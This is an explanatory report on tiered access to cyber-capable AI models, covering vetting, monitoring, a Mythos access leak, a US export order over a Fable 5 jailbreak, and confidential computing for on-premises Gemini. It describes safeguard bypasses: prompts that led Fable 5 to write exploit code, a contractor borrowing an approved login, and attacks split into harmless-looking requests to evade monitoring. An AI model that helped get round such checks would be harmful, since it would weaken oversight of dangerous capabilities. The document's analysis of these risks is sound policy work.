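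A separate programme gave vetted security teams access, with fewer blocks, to Claude Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's more widely available models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October, allowing ordinary security teams to apply for Mythos too.

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals and smaller organisations earlier. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for approved defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure. In August the company reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

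### How an application works

Applicants must first prove their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a physical passport or other government photo ID from an individual, and sometimes a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Each organisation makes one application, submitted by an owner or administrator of its account. OpenAI also requires an administrator to approve and submit a company's application, and individual applicants must be at least 18.

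The applicant then describes their security work and how they will use the model. This description may be enough for ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic wants evidence from anyone who plans to simulate attacks. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

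Providers also require customers to secure their own accounts. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, and makes customers replace their API keys every seven days. An API key is a secret string that lets a program sign in as the customer, and a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will forbid these keys even in its lowest tier and require phishing-resistant sign-in. This usually means a small hardware key, or a passkey stored on the user's device, that works only on the genuine website, so a user fooled by a fake login page has no code to give away. OpenAI has required hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Its May rules let organisations attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

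Applicants to Anthropic's higher tiers also declare that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. A vendor cannot easily verify these claims from outside, so it depends on the customer's honesty. Anthropic does enforce the sign-in requirements in software, by keeping a workspace in its developer console inactive until its settings meet them.

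Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks, although demand has slowed decisions on the middle tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest tier. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic might turn down an organisation if a government might be able to force it to hand over its access, or if it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so an honest applicant may still be a low priority. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak.

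Approval often takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to particular people or projects. In Codex, the user then has to turn on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in its middle tier and 25 in its highest. If a customer using the developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the access that approval gave them until it removes the extra users. This control fails closed, so a careless administrator could cut off access during an emergency by adding too many users.

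Anthropic keeps records of use and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But the customer keeps any exploit code and lists of flaws the model has already produced. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, as when the US government suspended Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### What each tier permits

The companies divide up security work in similar ways, but OpenAI also varies access by model.

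| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Examining suspected flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier main models, but generally standard safeguards on newer ones |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
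| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Similar to Daybreak Blue | Blocks on most attack work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development | Blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Fewest blocks |

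Neither company requires approval for basic work such as reviewing one's own code or patching known flaws. All three Anthropic tiers prohibit extortion, damage to the physical world and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding.

Removing the outer classifiers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had little effect on requests for advanced attack work, because the model itself still refused almost all of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a Blue tier that removed this screening but kept the model's trained refusals. The Red tier offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to refuse less. OpenAI tested how often each completed requests such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the outer screening and 2.0% without it, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

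Blue is more useful for less aggressive work. In an example from May, a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, with documentation. GPT-5.5 refused under its default settings but wrote the demonstration for an approved defender. It still refused to run the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to run the exploit on a live site and tested the tool on a local copy.

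Anthropic relies more on classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, are the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards that block or limit risky work. The difference between a public and a restricted model can therefore be a setting on Anthropic's servers, so anyone who gets into an account with the right setting gets the restricted abilities.

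Anthropic tested the effect of the access settings using CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-step cyber operations. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges under each setting, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without special access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

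The Red Team result is 68%, nearly the same as the 67.6% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5 with no safeguards. On this test, the middle tier removed nearly all the practical restriction. The benchmark consists of the attack work that Defense Access is meant to exclude, so the 46 blocks under that tier are less of a burden on defenders than the count suggests. Based on these figures, a thief would gain much more from a stolen Red Team account than from a stolen Defense account.

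Both companies allow tests only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but neither describes a technical check on who owns the target. OpenAI advises customers to list the authorised systems and enforce the list with permission settings. The customer controls those settings, so they would prevent a mistake more reliably than they would stop an engineer who wanted to try the tool on a neighbouring utility.

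### Customers the vendor can't watch

Monitoring works better when the vendor keeps records. An attacker can split an intrusion into many requests that each look harmless, and only someone comparing them over days or across accounts would notice the pattern. For this reason, Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days for every Mythos and Fable model, including when customers use them through another company's cloud.

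Many banks and hospitals do not want a vendor to store such material, so they ask for zero data retention, under which the vendor deletes requests and answers instead of keeping them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that regulated companies often found the 30-day rule difficult. It lets some of them keep zero retention for internal work. Classifiers still screen each of their requests as it arrives, but Anthropic has no stored history to search afterwards.

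Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will keep the records in cloud storage the customer controls while Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them. The system was not yet generally available in early December 2026.

OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes as a way to find patterns of misuse across related conversations without retaining them. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. Daybreak approval does not include zero retention. To use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised model, with zero retention, a project must first set up Private Safety Processing. How well this works depends on what the signal contains. If it only flags a problem, OpenAI would know that an account needs attention but might not know what the user was trying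 to do.

Customers who use a model through another company's platform often get less access. Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access through coding tools and other apps built on Claude. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, only customers with an exemption from data retention can use Anthropic's programme for now. The programme normally requires people to review the alerts that Anthropic's automated systems raise, which Bedrock does not yet allow. Google's cloud supports the programme, but customers may have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

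OpenAI's Daybreak models on Bedrock are from the older GPT-5.6 generation. According to Botcrawl, when OpenAI introduced an earlier cyber model, it warned that limits might apply on platforms where it had less information about users and the purpose of their requests.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Project Glasswing's access restrictions failed on the day Anthropic announced the project. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since 7 April. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named. The Next Web adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

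*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's explanation of how the users gained access to the model. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared.

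Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside supplier runs. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its own core systems.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the weakness was the supplier's access. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but people it had never approved could use the model through a contractor's permissions. Phishing-resistant sign-in would probably not have stopped this, because the contractor's login was apparently genuine. Limiting each supplier to the models it needed, or accepting connections only from known devices, might have stopped it. Making the model's location hard to guess would have helped only until somebody shared the location.

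Detection seems to have failed as well. The group used the model for two weeks, and the word "report" in Anthropic's statement suggests that the company may have learned of the access from someone outside it. Nobody claimed that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still end the access by closing the route.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but that was a guess. He is right that giving more people access makes a leak more likely, and this applies to any programme that approves organisations and lets them choose the users. Anthropic's newer rules reduce this risk in the two higher tiers by limiting access to the team named in the application.

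### A small water utility and its contractor

A town water utility with one IT manager can apply for Defense Access. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's October announcement, lists municipal utilities among the eligible operators. The IT manager would submit the application as the account's administrator, and Anthropic would check the manager's identity and the utility's registration.

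Anthropic might not check anyone besides the IT manager. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on the Team plan every user gets it automatically, including the billing clerk. To restrict it to the IT manager, the utility would need an Enterprise account or the developer console, where an administrator can assign access to particular people.

If the control network is isolated, someone would have to export program code and configuration files to a connected computer and upload them to the model from there. The resulting list of flaws would then be on the office network, which is easier to break into than the control network.

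Anthropic would also hold a copy of the findings, normally for at least 30 days. Automated systems scan the stored data for misuse, and people may review the alerts. A vendor that stores such records for many utilities becomes an attractive target itself. A small utility may not qualify for the arrangements that let larger customers avoid storage.

When an organisation relies on outside testers, Anthropic says the testing firm should apply for Red Team Access. The firm also needs separate approval to work for clients. Usually, the firm's own staff operate the model, and the client receives finished reports but not the raw output. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but doesn't let them share Daybreak with clients. It directs firms that want to build services for customers to a separate partner programme.

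A very small contractor may not qualify for penetration testing access. If a firm has no accreditation or similar proof, Anthropic requires it to have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and show some evidence of recent client work. Without such proof, a contractor who works alone can apply only for the lower tier, however skilled they are.

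The contractor could easily get around this by borrowing the utility's login. If the IT manager also lent out the hardware key, Anthropic would see an approved account doing plausible work on a water system, but the person it had verified would never use the tool. If the contractor also used the account for other clients, the logs might show unfamiliar networks, but a reviewer would have to notice and understand the difference. Anthropic could then withdraw access, and the utility would lose its security tool because of what its contractor did.

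### OpenAI's $1 billion offer

Cost is another obstacle for small organisations. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It gives priority to US water systems, grid operators, local governments and smaller banks, among others, and intends to extend the offer to other countries. OpenAI wants recipients to use the money within six months of the announcement.

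The offer includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which helps US state and local bodies defend their systems. An initial group of public agencies and water systems will receive access and guided training. The training may help a small utility more than the subsidy, because someone still has to decide which of the model's findings are real and arrange the repairs.

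OpenAI had already offered technical help and up to $1 million in free credits after recent attacks on US water systems. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and settings, prepare patches and confirm the fixes while the systems kept running.

According to the announcement, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. That count predates the offer and includes cybersecurity companies and law enforcement, so it does not measure uptake among utilities. The $1 billion is also hard for outsiders to value, because part of it is access to OpenAI's own products, which presumably cost the company less to provide than customers would pay.

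### Does restriction buy time?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that restricting access gives defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic compiled these figures from a survey of some of its partners and thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

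But the survey counts the flaws that partners found, not the ones they fixed. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. A head start does a water utility little good if it receives the patch for its pump controller on time but can't install it until the next maintenance shutdown.

The main objection to restriction, made by Jaya Baloo, is that it slows defenders more than attackers. The dates give her some support. Large companies were first offered Mythos in April, but a small utility could not apply to use it directly until the changes in October, six months later. If the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI found for open-weight models held for Mythos Preview, a comparable model could have become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. A small utility might therefore have been approved at about the same time as attackers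 got an equivalent model.

This estimate is rough because AISI's figure describes recent models in general, and an unusually strong model might take longer to match. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to reach the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would be December 2026 at the earliest. Small defenders also had alternatives before October: from the spring, they could apply to use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. By August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could scan their code with Mythos 5 through a ready-made product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

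Giving the large software makers early access can also protect organisations that never use the model. A small utility rarely writes the software in its controllers and usually can't repair it, so it depends on the manufacturer to find and patch flaws. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June maintain software that others rely on. This is a good reason to give them access first, though their access does not help a utility find mistakes in its own settings, such as a default password or an unnecessary remote connection.

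Publishing open weights also helps both defenders and attackers. A utility that fails a vendor's checks, or has no outside connection, can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending anyone a list of its weaknesses. An attacker can run the same model. Restricting access therefore delays both attackers and excluded defenders by the 4-to-7-month gap.

Baloo's objection is strongest for small organisations that need to test their systems by attacking them. Eligible applicants get Defense Access quickly if Anthropic meets its two-day target, but Red Team Access takes weeks and requires staff or credentials that many small firms lack. OpenAI's rules have a similar effect, because Blue users generally get its newest models only with standard safeguards. Small defenders who can't qualify for the higher tiers may not get unrestricted use of a model as strong as Astra until open models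 match it, which Peter Haigh expects in 2027.

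## The June 2026 export order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A customer that has passed a vendor's checks can still lose a model if a government orders the vendor to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

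Anthropic had released the models three days before the order, Fable 5 to the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

### What prompted the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and acted on it.

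Anthropic thought the finding was minor. When it repeated the work with other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The models tried included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

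Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that they also feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

### The "is informed" letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

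The order was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export law lets the Commerce Department use such a letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or ask for comments first. According to Just Security, it had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but not to restrict access to an AI model.

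*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, quotes the letter's main demand that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under these regulations, a foreign person is an organisation incorporated outside the United States, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with exceptions for some protected people such as refugees. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States under the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country.

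Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave for the order. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Although the second ground names particular countries, the order applied equally to a Canadian hospital and a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a broad requirement.

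### Is using a hosted model an export?

Customers use a hosted model remotely and never receive its weights. Until June 2026, the Commerce Department had consistently treated this kind of access as outside export law. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on for years. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

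The government's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is probably distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. A foreign laboratory could acquire much of a model's ability this way without holding its weights, and Anthropic itself has complained of this. Harvard Law Review argues that the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into an export, because export law allows companies to give foreigners in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the controlled source code.

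Some lawyers were less sceptical, including Rozenshtein (2026), who called the legal authority for the order plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order on 23 June, but the Commerce Department lifted it a week later.

The legal doubts are smaller for an on-premises deployment, because the weights themselves cross the border. A government would therefore have a stronger legal basis for blocking their delivery than for blocking a hosted account, but the vendor could not recall a copy already delivered.

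### Why everyone lost access

Hosted services do not normally record their users' citizenship. A typical subscriber supplies an e-mail address and a payment card, and the service can also see an internet address, which suggests a country. Anthropic might have used this information to block most users abroad, except those who disguised their location. It could not have identified a French engineer working in Boston on a visa, because that engineer would have an American card and an American internet address.

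Business customers make the problem harder. A company's software usually signs in with an API key that belongs to the organisation, so requests from all its employees look alike. If the company has built Claude into its own product, the user may be a client Anthropic has never heard of. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where the cloud provider manages the customer's account. To apply the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed nationality data from each of these companies, and they would have needed it from their own customers.

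Checking passports would not have been enough either. A French citizen with permanent residence in the United States is not a "foreign person" under the regulations, but a French citizen there on a work visa is. Anthropic would also have had to check every user's immigration status and keep those records up to date.

Even the Mythos 5 partners lost access, although there were few of them and Anthropic had chosen each one. Anthropic did not know the nationality of everyone on their security teams. It had 90 minutes on a Friday evening and faced the threat of criminal penalties, so shutting everything off was its only safe choice. With a few weeks' notice, it might have asked partners to certify their staff and kept some of them connected.

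### The approved list

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

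The exemption for foreign employees made this list enforceable, because Anthropic now needed to know only which organisation an account belonged to, and it already had that information. The government narrowed the restriction by dropping the nationality test within each approved organisation.

The new line oddly allowed a British engineer to use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at a British one. The original order had shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the June list was American. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies would get access, so an excluded utility could not easily compare itself with those approved.

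### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The second letter did not mention Fable 5. Before the government would release that model, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

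Anthropic acknowledged that its fix, a classifier, would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, days after the model came back, some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding tasks.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, he wrote in his third letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's customers therefore regained access on terms they had no part in setting, and they could lose it again in the same way.

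Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is accurate, the finding would score very low on added ability. An agreed scale might have given officials a reason to wait for a fix, though they would not be required to use it.

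The suspension lasted for different lengths of time depending on the model and the customer.

| Model and customers | Access ended | Access returned | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, on Anthropic's own services | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Fable 5, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 12 June | Soon after 1 July | At least 19 days |
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | 12 June | From 26 June, as Anthropic reconnected them | At least 14 days |
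| Mythos 5, other Glasswing partners that had it | 12 June | Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government on 30 June | At least 18 days |

Commentators usually say the models were offline for 18 days, which counts only to the day the government lifted the order.

### The effect on defenders

Two days after the order took effect, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders sent the administration a letter asking it to lift the order. They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". CEPA later made much the same argument.

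There seems to be no documented case of a hospital, bank or utility that missed a flaw or suffered a break-in because of the suspension. The only customer with a detailed public complaint is Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and is not known as a security company. The experts' letter is therefore evidence that defenders were worried, but it does not measure harm.

The timing probably limited the damage. Few organisations could have come to depend on the models in the three days they had been available. Anthropic's other models kept working, and a security team could go back to whatever it had used the week before. A suspension would do much more harm to a hospital that had spent a year building its patching routine around one model.

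### The June executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Mayer Brown describes it as creating a way for developers and the government to cooperate voluntarily on releasing frontier models. The order also provides for a clearinghouse where government agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has agreed to join the clearinghouse.

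The order does not appear to let officials choose a model's customers, but in practice they had a large say in this by the end of the month. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 exemption, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Fortune (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

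HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review is, because export controls on Anthropic's models followed so soon after the order. A developer that had seen a competitor lose its newest product on a Friday evening would find it hard to refuse a request from the same government. After the suspension, Anthropic promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards so that they could test both before a broad release.

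Government review before release helps customers because officials can find a problem while only a few testers have the model, before a hospital would have to switch off a security tool. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. The June export order fell far short of that standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

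*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for such problems. The government could, for example, have given Anthropic a week to fix the bypass, or restricted only security-related requests. The second option would have relied on data Anthropic already had, because its classifiers sorted requests by subject, but the company lacked the data needed to enforce a bar on foreigners.

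### Depending on a service that someone else can withdraw

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic hosted the models. The company had to change only its own servers, and no customer anywhere could keep using the models. By contrast, Cellebrite's tools still worked in Russia three months after the company withdrew, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Hosting is therefore a major advantage for a vendor or government trying to stop a dangerous tool.

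For customers, the same feature is a risk that their own security work cannot reduce. A German bank that used Fable 5 had done nothing wrong, was not a party to the letter and had no chance to respond before it lost access to the model. The order also prompted calls in other countries to depend less on American technology.

A customer can prepare by keeping a second tool ready. A tool from another American vendor would help if the first vendor had a technical failure or a dispute with the government, but less if officials restricted several models at once, as they did in late June with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines would have kept running throughout, but it would be somewhat weaker, and the customer would have to secure and maintain it without a vendor's help.

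## Gemini with encrypted weights on air-gapped servers

Google sells a closed model for sites with no outside connection. In April 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that customers would be able to run Gemini, Google's main family of models, on servers in their own buildings. That August, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the air-gapped version was generally available. Google therefore has to leave the weights on a machine that someone else owns without giving the owner a usable copy. To do this, Google and NVIDIA, which makes the AI processors, rely on confidential computing, techniques that protect data even while a processor is working on it.

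### The connected and air-gapped versions

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) runs Google's cloud services on servers at the customer's site. It comes in a version that stays connected to Google and an air-gapped version. The air-gapped version needs no connection to Google or the internet and can "remain disconnected in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. By April 2025 it had authorisation for Secret and Top Secret US government work. Customers without a data centre can use a hosting company such as Cirrascale, which offers Gemini on GDC with or without a connection.

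Google publishes much more about the connected version. Google Cloud requires a particular Dell server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. The customer sends Google the server's identification numbers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The documented release supports one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

For GDC in general, Google lists NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Google says Intel's TDX protects the CPUs and NVIDIA's confidential computing protects the GPUs. In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck announced a 2026 preview of Gemini on Blackwell and the newer Blackwell Ultra.

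| | Connected GDC | Air-gapped GDC |
|---|---|---|
| What the system protects during use | Model weights and prompts | Sensitive data, presumably including the weights |
| Link to Google | Constant | None |
| Who checks the machine's software | Google, using Intel's attestation services | Unclear from Google's documents |
| Who holds the key to the weights | Unclear from Google's documents | Unclear from Google's documents |
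| How updates arrive | Google manages the software over the connection | Staff carry them in on a portable drive |
| What Google can see | Whether the machine still passes its checks | Nothing, unless the customer sends it |

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states most clearly that the system protects the weights, but it covers only the connected version. NVIDIA claims more broadly that model owners can guard against unauthorised access and tampering when Gemini runs on customers' premises. Google presumably also encrypts the weights it sends to air-gapped sites, but its public documents omit the most important details.

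### Keeping the machine's owner out

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a processor has to decrypt the file to use it, and an administrator with full control of the machine could then copy the contents from memory. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains how confidential computing addresses this risk by running sensitive work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, is not supposed to be able to read.

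Cloud companies first offered TEEs to reassure customers, such as a bank renting a server, that the cloud company's staff couldn't read their records. When the bank runs Gemini on its own server, the same hardware also has to keep the bank's administrators from reading Google's weights. NVIDIA advertises both kinds of protection for Gemini, saying that the hardware hides the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data from whoever operates it and also hides the model from the customer.

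Anyone with the right processor can start a TEE and run any software in it, including a program that writes out the decrypted weights. The vendor therefore needs proof of what software is running before it releases the decryption key.

### From start-up to decryption

Attestation provides that proof. Details differ between chips, but the sequence generally has five steps.

1. **Measured start-up.** The server starts from a small piece of code that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware. Before each further program runs, the code already running calculates the program's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip adds each hash to a running record: new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program). A change to any program therefore changes the final record.
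2. **Signed report.** The chip puts the record in a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The report also contains a random number that the checker has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one.
3. **Comparison.** The checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's certificate. It then compares the record with a list of approved values.
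4. **Key release.** If everything matches, a key store encrypts the key to the weights using the public key in the report. Only the TEE that produced the report can decrypt it.
5. **Decryption.** Software in the TEE decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPUs' protected memory. The disk never holds a readable copy.

The record has to cover everything that could interfere with the model. Dell, Google's hardware partner, mentions the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware), the operating system and the device drivers. If the record left out the drivers, an altered one might read the weights as it passed them to the GPU.

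*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's H100 GPU supports this process. NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each chip at manufacture, and the chip refuses to run firmware without a valid signature. A TEE in the server's main processor verifies the GPU's report. The GPU's protection therefore depends partly on the main processor, so a weakness in either could expose the model.

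### Moving the checker inside the gap

The connected version of Gemini needs a constant internet connection for attestation. It exchanges a regular heartbeat signal with Google, and if this stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the TEEs hosting the model shut down until the signal returns. Google could therefore presumably revoke access by no longer responding, which would stop the model within about half an hour. But a power company that cut its outside links during an attack would lose the model just as quickly.

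An air-gapped network has to contain the checker, the key store, the certificates that show which chips are genuine, and the lists of chips that the manufacturer has revoked. A connected customer gets the certificates by subscribing to an Intel service and giving Google the access keys for it. Machines behind an air gap can't contact that service, so somebody has to download the files and carry them in.

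Files carried into an air-gapped site go out of date. Suppose a site loads new revocation lists every quarter, and the manufacturer revokes a chip the day after a delivery because somebody has extracted its private key. The local checker would accept reports forged with that key for the next three months. The vendor could program the checker to reject any list more than 30 days old, but a late delivery would then lock the company out of the security tool.

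Repairs can cause the same problem. If a plant replaces a failed GPU, the spare's certificate may be missing from the local store, or its firmware version may not be on the approved list. Gekker and colleagues warn that firmware updates can change the values that attestation measures, so an operator has to bring in the new approved values before the new firmware. A site with one server and no tested spare could be without the model until someone brings the missing certificate or approved values on a drive.

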